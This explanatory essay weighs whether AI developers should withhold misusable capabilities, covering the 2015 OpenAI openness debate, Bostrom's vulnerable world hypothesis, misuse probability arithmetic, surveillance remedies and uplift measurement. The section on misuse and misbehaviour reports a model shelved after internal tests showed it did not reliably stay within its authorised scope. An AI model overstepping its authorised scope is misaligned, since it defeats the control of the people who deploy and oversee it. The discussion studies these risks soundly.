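# Whether to withhold powerful AI capabilities that could be misused

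## The button remark and the question behind it

Whoever builds a powerful AI system has to decide who else may use it. Much of what such a system can do is harmless whoever uses it, but some of its capabilities could let a single person do great damage, and people who build or study AI disagree about whether the public should have those. An early version of this dispute arose in December 2015, when a group of Silicon Valley founders and investors announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that promised to make its AI freely available to everyone.

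In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk, later his co-chairman at OpenAI, that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would then be good for someone other than Google to do it first. By December this worry about Google had become a broader case for spreading AI widely. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview excerpted in *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, that one could want many AIs or a small number, and that many was probably good. He pictured AI as an extension of each person's will, much as email and phone apps already are. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) quotes his argument that the best defence against misuse is "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no small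 group would hold a power that everyone else lacked.

Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil and used its work. Scott Alexander (2015) reproduces the exchange in *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Musk called it an excellent question that the founders had debated quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and that "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements", and therefore that many AIs in many hands would stop the occasional bad actor. If there were only one AI, vastly more powerful than anything else, he said, there would be nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

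The comparison is the stronger half of Altman's answer, because there he denies that limiting an AI to a few people keeps it from the wrong people. The first half depends on more than how many people are honest. Honest neighbours can contain a burglar because they can lock their doors, call the police and perhaps recover the goods. But no number of neighbours can contain someone whose first act nobody can block or undo, and Altman gave no reason to think that every dangerous use of AI could be blocked or undone.

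People usually attribute the short reply to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* first led many people to worry about AI. In paraphrase, the reply is that it is a bad idea to give everyone a button that could harm the world. Even if nearly everyone left it alone, one person pressing it could cause the harm. The button argument applies this reasoning to AI: a capability that would let one person do great harm should not go to everyone, because someone will use it that way. Bostrom later generalised the idea into the vulnerable world hypothesis, according to which some technologies would by default destroy the civilisation that invents them.

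A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a harsher version in the discussion *Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world*. The commenter imagines that everyone has a button that could destroy all life on the planet, and doubts that it would stay unpressed for more than a few hours, since it only takes one person. Hardly anybody would defend handing out that button, but the case is easy because of what the story leaves out. The button has no good use, so nobody loses anything by going without it. Pressing it takes no skill or equipment, and no second button cancels the first. The story also leaves out anyone who controls all the buttons and might be a danger too. An AI capability can differ from the button in all these ways, and in his reply to Levy, Altman is in effect betting that it does.

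Alexander also opposed OpenAI's plan, but for a largely different reason from Bostrom's. His essay opens with an invented history in which a 1920s elite fears that one nation will monopolise the uranium bomb. Its physicists find a design that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine, but a small mistake in assembly blows up the hemisphere. The elite posts instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. In the story, carelessness with a device that is very hard to build safely is enough to cause the disaster, even if nobody intends harm.

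If Dr. Evil ever used a superintelligent AI, Alexander wrote, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean that somebody had the AI under control. He proposed thinking instead about a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. People had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs as he goes, he loses that advantage, and the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

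Alexander granted that this depends on how AI develops. If systems improve slowly and stay easy to control, who controls them becomes the real question, and OpenAI's model "makes the most sense". He feared a hard takeoff, a jump from feeble to superhuman AI too quick for anyone to test the systems in between. He thought none of the harms that openness was supposed to prevent were grave enough to justify that risk. A dominant company could lose its lead, as Microsoft did to Apple and Google. Rich people might get better versions of a product that costs almost nothing to copy. Governments would step in before any private user grew strong enough to defy them, unless that user's AI grew too fast for them to notice. Alexander conceded that Dr. Evil would be a real worry if his AI grew that fast and still stayed well-behaved, but he took this as one more reason not to give Dr. Evil the research.

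The dilemma is neat, and it relies heavily on the state. Alexander asked whether a private owner of AI could become more powerful than the government, but said little about a government that held the strongest AI itself. His essay therefore answers the founders' worry about concentrated power less well than he thought.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

The 2015 quarrel conflated two reasons for withholding an AI system. One is misuse, harm that a person deliberately causes with the system. The other is misbehaviour, harm that the system causes against its users' wishes. Levy asked about misuse. Alexander replied about misbehaviour, and complained that everyone else was discussing who would "use" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave. Bostrom had both in mind at one time or another. Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* reports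 his warnings that having several AIs around "does not guarantee that they will act in the interests of humans" and that proliferation could make the technology harder to regulate. The button remark, though, concerns misuse, because a button does what the person pressing it expects.

A recent case of the second kind shows why the two need separate treatment. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026). The report mentions no criminals, and a well-intentioned bank that used such a model on its own accounts would run the risk too.

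Misuse and misbehaviour also need different remedies. A developer can limit misuse by choosing who can use the model, since the danger comes from the user. This does much less to prevent misbehaviour, because a model that oversteps its instructions may do so even for a trustworthy user or the developer's own staff. Training the model to follow instructions more closely would fix the fault that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, but it would make the model a more dependable tool for an attacker unless the developer also trained it to refuse attackers.

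Both reasons can apply at once, as when a reckless person runs a badly controlled system for a bad purpose and nobody can say which fault did the damage. The button argument, taken alone, holds only if a model that does exactly what its users ask would still be too dangerous for everyone to have. Alexander considered that danger a luxury problem in 2015, when nobody knew whether a powerful AI would follow instructions at all. Eleven years later, Levy's question has become a practical one because companies sell systems that do most of what their customers ask.

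### Capabilities and the range of access

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software. A developer can withhold one of a model's capabilities and release the rest, for instance by training the public version to refuse certain requests. Developers therefore rarely have to choose between releasing a whole model and releasing nothing.

Most of the dangerous capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve beneficial or protective ends as well as harmful ones. The choice would still be easy if they were only dangerous. A programmer who has found a flaw in software can repair it or break in through it, and the work of finding it is the same either way. A witness before the Canadian parliament gave a biological example, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. People want models that help to discover new drugs. The witness asked whether they would also want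 those models if the same models might help someone make an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon, and whether such models should be open source. The button analogy is weakest here, because withholding a dual-use capability from the public also takes it away from people who would have done good with it.

A developer who decides to give access can stop at several points.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
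|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Change the model, restrict it or delete it |
| Selected users | Outsiders whom the developer has chosen, such as security teams or official testers | Check who they are, watch what they do, end their access |
| Public hosted access | Anyone with an account, while the model stays on the provider's computers | Monitor use, block some requests, close accounts, repair safeguards |
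| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's trained parameters, to run or change as they like | Publish a newer version, with no hold over the old copies |

The first three steps can be reversed. A provider that finds criminals among its customers can cut off their access the same day. But once people can download a model with open weights, no one can roll back all the existing copies or make sure that they receive safety updates, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The report also lists benefits of open weights, including wider research and more people looking for a model's flaws. It describes a growing consensus that releases should be judged by their marginal risk, which is how much a release raises or lowers a danger compared with what closed models and other technologies already make possible.

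People use the word "withhold" for any release short of the fullest, so they often talk past one another. Altman promised Levy in 2015 that OpenAI's work would be open source and usable by everyone, as though these were one promise. In February 2023 Musk complained that OpenAI had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company", as Fortune (2023) reported. By then the public had taken up OpenAI's ChatGPT faster than almost any product before it. OpenAI had kept half of the promise, since it had opened ChatGPT to the public without releasing the weights.

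In the argument over misuse, withholding has the narrower sense of keeping a capability from the general public, whether from everyone outside the developer or from all but selected users. A person can oppose open weights for a strong model and still want everybody to have hosted access to it, because a developer that hosts the model can still turn users away. Someone else may think the developer too easy to fool. The button analogy doesn't help decide between them, since "giving it to everyone" could describe either hosted access or downloadable weights.

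Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, pointed out that openness isn't a single scale, because a developer can decide separately whether to share papers, data and code. She thought papers and data were fairly safe to share, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from them. She called releasing all the code needed to run a human-level AI "extremely unsafe", since anyone with enough computing power could run it and nobody could easily shut it down. She didn't want total secrecy either, and suggested publishing the code that specifies a system's aims but not the code that pursues them. That suggestion is hard to apply to present-day models, which get most of their behaviour from training and don't have their aims written out in a few lines that the public could inspect. Her distinction between materials is more applicable today, because releasing trained weights gives people a working system,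 while publishing a paper gives them only a description.

Even people who favour openness disagree about its limits. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) collected proposals from groups of participants who broadly agreed that openness takes power away from dominant firms. One group declared openness compulsory but also wanted systems "closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities", and gave no test for deciding when that was necessary.

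### From the founding plan to restricted models

OpenAI's founders had privately allowed for something like a button before they announced the organisation. In an email to Musk on 20 November 2015, which OpenAI (2024) has published, Altman wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. The email records a plan and doesn't prove that the bylaws ever included the rule. But the plan seems inconsistent with what Altman told Levy a few weeks later, that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

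Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, went further in a 2016 email that became public in March 2024. He considered the scenario that troubled Alexander, a hard takeoff in a world where making an AI safe adds to the difficulty of building it. In that case, he argued, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe AI, so it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term, because it helped recruitment.

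The email distinguishes the benefits of AI from the means of making it, as others have. *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project* (Dobrev, 2018) argues that the benefits of the technology should belong to everyone but the technology itself should not, just as nuclear power can light every house while its workings stay secret. The distinction is less clear when the benefit is a capability, because someone who may use a system that finds flaws in software has both the benefit and the danger without knowing how the system works. Keeping the science secret slows down rival builders but does little to stop a customer with bad intentions.

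Sutskever also left open how anyone would know that the time for less openness had come, and his critics had no better test. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, argued that if OpenAI's work did bear on superintelligence, the laboratory's existence made an arms race with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, more likely, and its published results helped groups that might care less about safety. Yet the post also accepted that research which isn't dangerously close to superintelligence is better shared than not, and that OpenAI's work was probably still of that kind. Both sides could therefore agree to share now and close later, yet disagree completely about when to close. *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (Bostrom, 2017) also described a trade-off that changes over time, with mostly beneficial effects in the short term and complex ones later.

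In practice, OpenAI became less open in stages. In 2019 it initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared malicious use. It offered later flagship models as hosted services without releasing their weights. In September 2026, Axios reported in "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools" that the company was reserving the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model for a small group of testers.

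Fear of misuse was never the only pressure to withhold models. According to OpenAI's own timeline, it had realised by early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power, and in March 2019 it announced a company that could pay investors a capped profit. A business that sells access to a model has an interest in not giving the model away, and outsiders can't tell from the decision to withhold it whether the motive was safety or profit. Sutskever's email is some evidence that the safety reason was sincere, since OpenAI had nothing to sell in early 2016. The email's remark about recruitment shows that openness had a practical use as well.

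## The argument for withholding, premise by premise

The button remark owes some of its force to its brevity. At full length the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The capability lets one person or a small group cause very great harm.
2. If everyone has it, someone will use it to cause that harm.
3. Defences will not prevent the harm or repair it in time.
4. Withholding the capability keeps it from the people who would use it this way.
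5. Withholding it costs less than the harm it avoids.

Therefore the developer should withhold the capability.

The argument needs all five premises. Cars meet the second, because people occasionally drive them into crowds, but the harm is too limited to justify taking cars away from everyone else. A capability for spreading disease would be far less alarming if a vaccine arrived within days. Withholding a recipe is pointless when every library has a copy. Someone who accepts all of this may still think that misuse would harm the public less than going without the capability, or leaving it to a few companies and governments.

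The analogy supplies only the first two premises. People who hear it tend to assume the rest without noticing, because nothing in the story casts doubt on them. In the exchange with Levy that *Should AI Be Open?* reproduces, Altman denied the third premise. His fear of a single all-powerful AI is relevant to the fifth, because it implies that concentrated power is a drawback of withholding.

Four of the premises depend on facts about particular AI systems and the people around them: how much a system adds to what an attacker could already do, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, whom withholding would stop and whom it would only delay, and who would gain power from withholding. Much of premise 2, by contrast, is arithmetic.

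### The chance that somebody presses

Suppose N people have the button and each independently presses it with probability p. Each person leaves it alone with probability 1 − p, so all N leave it alone with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one press is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one press is 0.1% with 1,000 users, 63% with a million, and over 99.99% with ten million. This calculation already includes Altman's claim that most people are good, since on average 999,999 of every million users do nothing wrong.

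When p is small, the answer depends almost entirely on N times p, the expected number of presses. Making people a hundred times less likely to press has the same effect as giving the button to a hundredth as many people.

| Chance that any one user presses | 1,000 users | 1 million users | 10 million users | 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 63% | over 99.99% | practically 100% |
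| One in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% | 10% | over 99.99% |
| One in 10 billion | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% |

So premise 2 doesn't always hold. If p is one in 10 billion, a developer could give the button to ten million people and probably none of them would press it. But nobody knows p, and no survey could measure a probability that small. To keep the chance of a press below 1% among a hundred million users, p would have to be under about one in 10 billion, or less than one willing person on Earth.

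The value of p is also harder to interpret for a real capability than for a button, because anyone who presses a button succeeds. For a real capability, p combines the chance that a person wants to do the harm, the chance that this person tries, and the chance that the attempt succeeds. If one user in a million would try to cause a disaster with an AI system, and one attempt in a hundred would work, p falls to one in 100 million and the next row down in the table applies. How far p falls depends on how much skill and equipment the attacker would still need beyond what the system provides.

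John Sotos, a physician and US Air Force colonel, extended the calculation over time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) supposes that E people, groups or states can each end civilisation, and that each does so with probability P in any given year. The chance that civilisation lasts y years is then (1 − P)^(E × y), and its median lifetime is roughly 0.7 / (E × P) years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) gives the example of 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing it each year. The median is then 231 years. With 30,000 biologists it is 23 years. For a million, the same formula gives about eight months.

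To get a real-world figure, Sotos counted the people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. He was estimating how many people might be able to exploit a dangerous genetic technique if somebody discovered one, and he granted that good defences would shrink the number. These people can't end civilisation at present. If they all could, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so each year, civilisation's median lifetime would be about 39 years.

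Sotos also claimed that survival becomes less likely if P varies around a given average. This is true when P differs from person to person. If 999,999 users would never press and one certainly will, the average is still one in a million, but the chance of a press is 100% instead of 63%. The claim is false when the uncertainty is about something all the users share. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capability can do the feared harm at all, and that if it can, each user has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing it. The average is again one in a million, and with ten million users the simple formula makes disaster practically certain. But the true chance is 10%, because if the capability can't do the harm, the number of users doesn't matter.

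This correction matters a good deal for AI because much of the doubt is about whether a system can do the dangerous thing at all. A developer who is unsure about that can't multiply a guessed probability by the number of customers and conclude that disaster is nearly certain. In the example, the release carries a 10% risk of disaster. Most people would still refuse to run that risk, but their reason would be the size of the harm, and someone could reasonably ask what they were giving up by refusing.

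Deterrence has to lower p a long way to be enough. Ten million users, each with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing, make ten expected presses. If the threat of prison stops nine out of ten of the people who would press, the expected number falls to one, and the chance of at least one press is still 63%. If it stops 99 out of a hundred, the chance is about 10%. The people who remain are also the hardest to deter. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), called them "the apocalyptic residual", meaning those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. He thought they made deterrence inadequate against the most destructive technologies even if the police caught every culprit.

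Extortionists, by contrast, want to stay free and spend the money, so a provider that knows its customers' names and keeps records of what they do can deter many of them. There are probably far more extortionists than would-be destroyers of the world. Bostrom made much the same point about hackers, arguing that some will shut down a city's services for ransom but that far fewer must be willing to use nuclear weapons. Because fewer people usually want the worse harms, it would be a mistake to combine the p for ransomware with the size of the harm from an engineered plague.

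The probabilities change again if the harm takes several people. If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing, a million users have a 63% chance of including at least one willing person, but only a 0.4% chance of including five or more. Ten million users have a 97% chance of including at least five, but the willing people still have to find one another, and any stranger they approach may call the police. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment on Bostrom's paper, Ćirković thinks that even the easiest kinds of mass destruction probably need some minimum number of people working together.

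That helps less than it seems to, because the calculation treats people as independent, but real conspirators influence one another. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, recruited its members and then led them to murder, so it didn't need five people who were already murderous to meet by chance. Bostrom noted that both Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

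### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom applied this sort of reasoning to technology as a whole. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn with no way to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributed this to luck rather than careful policy.

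Bostrom's main example is a counterfactual about nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, irritated by a newspaper report that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

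Bostrom's imaginary Szilard realizes that he must keep the discovery secret but can't. Other physicists won't stop publishing unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret. Even if he persuades President Roosevelt to ban physics outside secure government laboratories, dismissed students guess at the reason, employees accidentally reveal details, and scientists abroad make the discovery themselves. After a few cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, search homes and execute people on the spot for owning banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

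The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has first moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is his description of the present world, and it has three parts:

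- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all states to cooperate, least of all when national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

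Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question and added that nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

Bostrom divided the black balls into four types. A Type-1 vulnerability, "easy nukes", is a technology so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it. In Type-2a, "safe first strike", powerful actors such as states can do the damage and have strong reasons to, for instance because whoever attacks first wins. He included a race to build superintelligent AI here too, if it tempts the leading developer to launch before its system is safe. In Type-2b, "worse global warming", millions of ordinary people each do slight damage because they benefit from it. Type-0, "surprising strangelets", covers accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet.

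The button is a Type-1 vulnerability. Ordinary people have no reason to press it, and it is dangerous only because so many people can reach it. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Easy nukes could therefore ruin civilisation even though each bomb destroys only one city. A few hundred of those people would have to act, but they wouldn't have to know of one another.

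Ease of use and destructiveness can make up for each other. Bostrom describes a bomb of a few kilotons that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks most cities would survive in a world where such bombs were possible. If five such people could instead spend the year making a germ that could kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would last only a few years. An AI capability could therefore satisfy premise 1 even if it were far from easy to use, provided that a single success did enough damage.

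Bostrom considered four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. The first is to restrict technological development. He rejected a general halt as unrealistic and ruinous, but favoured slowing the most dangerous work and speeding up protective work. The second is to change people's motives so that fewer people, or none, would want to cause mass destruction. The third is policing good enough to stop practically every attempt, and the fourth is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. He thought only the last two together would deal with most of the possible vulnerabilities.

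He doubted that changing people's motives would help much, estimating that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. The next dangerous invention might need one willing user to devastate the world, or a hundred, or ten thousand, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Halving the residual moves it by less than a third of one step, which is about 10% of the range if the possibilities span three steps and 5% if they span six. The same reasoning limits what a developer could achieve by making its customers slightly nicer. Selecting a few thousand customers out of a hundred million would have a much larger effect, because it lowers the number by four or five steps.

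The hypothesis and the button argument are often mentioned together, but they lead to different advice. In the easy nukes story, an attempt to withhold a secret fails because the secret is simple and other people can find it for themselves. The story therefore supports the first three premises but is a counterexample to the fourth. Bostrom called censorship "at best a stopgap measure". He had a higher opinion of restricting access to equipment, which he regarded as an excellent defence against some threats, though useless when the ingredients are in every home. He suggested, for example, that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody could simply buy a DNA synthesis machine. AI developers who offer hosted access have a similar arrangement.

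### Friendly worlds

The physicist Michael Nielsen named the opposing view the "Friendly World Hypothesis" in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). On this view, people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. Nielsen thought that many positions lie between this hypothesis and Bostrom's, and he didn't frame it as the exact negation of Bostrom's. He wrote that he had implicitly believed the Friendly World Hypothesis for most of his life but had come to doubt it, and he complained that many technology enthusiasts treat it as too obvious to need an argument.

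There is an argument that no simple arrangement of common materials could destroy the world. If one could, we might expect it to have come about by accident long ago, and we wouldn't be here. Physicists have used this reasoning to dismiss ice-nine, the novelist Kurt Vonnegut's imaginary form of ice that freezes all the water it touches. Nielsen replies that even over billions of years, chance has tried only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. A person who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones instead of searching at random.

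Nielsen illustrates this with a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium, each grain coated with a thin layer of oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, and anyone who learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen admits he has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry. If it holds up, the planet is a vulnerable world whose inhabitants would have every reason to think it friendly. The example counters the argument from our survival by showing that a past without catastrophe can't settle whether a world is vulnerable, but it is no evidence that Earth is.

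Nielsen doubts that the vulnerable world hypothesis can be tested in the usual sense, since it concerns every technology that anyone might ever invent. How destructive a technology is also depends on what protections exist against it. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building regulations, and a germ is less dangerous to people who are already immune.

A developer can decide whether to release a model without knowing whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Bostrom's threshold of 15% of humanity is about 1.2 billion deaths. A capability that let one person kill 100,000 people would fall far short of that, so it could exist even if the hypothesis is false, and there would still be a good case for withholding it. If the hypothesis is true, developers still can't use it to identify which invention would be catastrophic, and a developer who withheld everything because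 of it would lose many beneficial inventions.

Ćirković objects to the urn for a related reason. Technologies grow out of earlier technologies, so he thinks researchers could map the possibilities in advance, identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares the task to repairing an engine, which has thousands of parts but can be fixed by a mechanic who knows how they fit together. Bostrom had partly conceded the point by suggesting that the balls might differ in texture, which would give some clue to their colour. Withholding AI capabilities selectively depends on such clues, because a developer has to recognise a dangerous capability before releasing it.

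Nielsen (2025) later applied the hypothesis directly to AI in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that the danger of superintelligent AI comes mainly from the technological power it would confer, and less from the chance that it might go rogue. If he is right, making AI systems obedient would leave much of the danger in place, and could even add to it by speeding up the development of more powerful systems.

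### The price of stopping every press

Bostrom's remedy for a Type-1 vulnerability alarmed many readers more than the vulnerability did. He argued that if everyone already has the dangerous technology, a state can prevent disaster only by watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. He described such a system using deliberately Orwellian names. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can send a drone or the police. He calculated that watching all of humanity would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

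In a large population, someone is likely to press the button even if very few people would, and those few are hard to identify. Bostrom thought that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, there are about 8,000 plotters in the world, and that ratio would mean jailing 800,000 innocent people. Even keeping to that ratio would require remarkably accurate detection, because a method that catches every plotter could wrongly accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

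Bostrom listed several of the dangers himself. Despots could use such a system to protect themselves from revolt, and an intolerant majority could use it against anyone who lived differently. A world government that fell into bad hands might never allow an alternative. But he said he would discuss these drawbacks very little because they were already well known, and he didn't judge whether the protection was worth these risks. The economist Robin Hanson thought this was one-sided. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should look for unfamiliar harms as well. That seems fair, because examining one side of a trade-off can show a reason to give up some liberty but not whether that reason is good enough.

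Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule adds people to the apocalyptic residual, so surveillance might defeat its own purpose. He names this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Heavier surveillance could embitter more people, which would then require still heavier surveillance. A novel is thin evidence for this, although the mechanism is believable. But Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. If he's right, doubling it shouldn't raise the risk by much more than that, and policing that stopped nearly every attempt would outweigh the increase.

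Nielsen also disliked the idea of living under Big Brother but thought surveillance shouldn't be rejected by reflex. He observed that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the average citizen, yet seems to have done little harm with that knowledge. He asked whether anyone could design what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it would detect preparations for catastrophe and otherwise leave people at least as free as they are now. He offered no design, but he saw reason for hope because past systems served the regimes that built them and rarely had outside oversight, so in his view nobody has seriously tried to build a better kind.

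This bears on withholding only indirectly, because the Panopticon is a remedy for a world in which everyone already has the dangerous capability. If a developer never releases the capability, the state doesn't need to watch everybody, so a person who hates surveillance has a reason to favour withholding. But that reason lasts only as long as nobody else builds the capability. If a rival can build it, keeping it scarce means watching the rivals, and perhaps everyone with enough computers to become one. Hosted access also requires some surveillance, though less, since a provider can only catch misuse by looking at what its customers do. Both kinds of surveillance count as drawbacks under premise 5, as does the power that withholding leaves with whoever keeps the capability.

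### Fears that did not come true

People have predicted this kind of disaster before. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that as he walked the streets he pictured St Paul's and the British Museum as heaps of rubble surrounded by corpses. In the speech, which EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes, he warned that this was a real probability throughout the civilised world unless nations abolished war. Nations have not abolished war, but nobody has used an atomic bomb in a war in the eight decades since.

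Russell worried about governments, so his fear was closer to Bostrom's Type-2a than to the button. It also isn't clear that he was wrong. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, eighty peaceful years would still have been 45% likely. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had a less than even chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war. He also mentions scholars who think the danger was always very low, and a single history isn't enough evidence to tell which view is right.

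Hanson's version of the charge is about individuals and is harder to answer. He wrote that many people in technology say guns, germs, planes and hacking are making it steadily easier for small groups to do great damage, but that he had yet to see anyone produce data showing such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Kelly may have exaggerated, since a pilot who crashes an airliner can kill hundreds, although an arsonist in a city of wooden houses might once have killed as many. Hanson also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who had compared weapons by a standard index of lethality. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.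 Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. One of Hanson's readers objected, correctly, that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build, but according to Bostrom no non-state group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon.

This record counts against premise 1 much more than against premise 2. Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda were willing to cause mass death and tried to get the means, but the difficulty of obtaining and using those means kept them from doing far worse. On this reading, past fears did not come true because no one had made mass killing easy. If an AI system could replace the support team that Sandberg mentions by supplying the skills a lone attacker lacks, this record would be a poor guide to the risk from AI.

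Hanson also worried that, as lawyers say, "bad cases make bad law". He thought people can find extreme and unlikely scenarios to support either more control or less, and that it is very hard to weigh one kind against the other. Somebody can imagine a catastrophe involving almost any powerful tool, so a developer that withholds every capability on that basis will withhold nearly all of them. Anyone who fears a new technology can reply that this time the means will be easy, but that reply needs evidence that a particular capability removes the obstacles that defeated Aum Shinrikyo.

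## How much current AI adds to a would-be attacker

The first premise of the button argument is true of an AI capability only if the system supplies what attackers such as Aum Shinrikyo have so far needed and lacked, whether that is skill, materials or time. Someone who gets perfect explanations of laboratory work from an AI system still needs a laboratory.

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. They express it as a ratio or a difference, and the two can give opposite impressions. If AI raises an attacker's chance of success from one in a million to three in a million, the chance triples, but only two more attackers in every million succeed. If it raises the chance from 40% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.5, but twenty more attackers in every hundred succeed.

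Neither figure measures how many people try, and AI could raise that number too. Suppose AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and, by making the project look feasible, led twice as many people to try. There would then be 2.8 times as many successes. An experiment that assigns the task to every participant can detect only the first effect.

### Measuring uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which researchers give two randomly chosen groups a harmless version of a dangerous task, let only one group use AI, and compare the results. Trials are slow, and developers have often replaced the models by the time the results appear. A simulated attack is quicker. Testers have the model attack a target built for the test and see how far it gets. But this has no comparison group, so it measures what the model can do, and testers have to infer the uplift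 from that. This is easy when a model does everything by itself, because a person who can only type an instruction gains nearly all of the model's ability.

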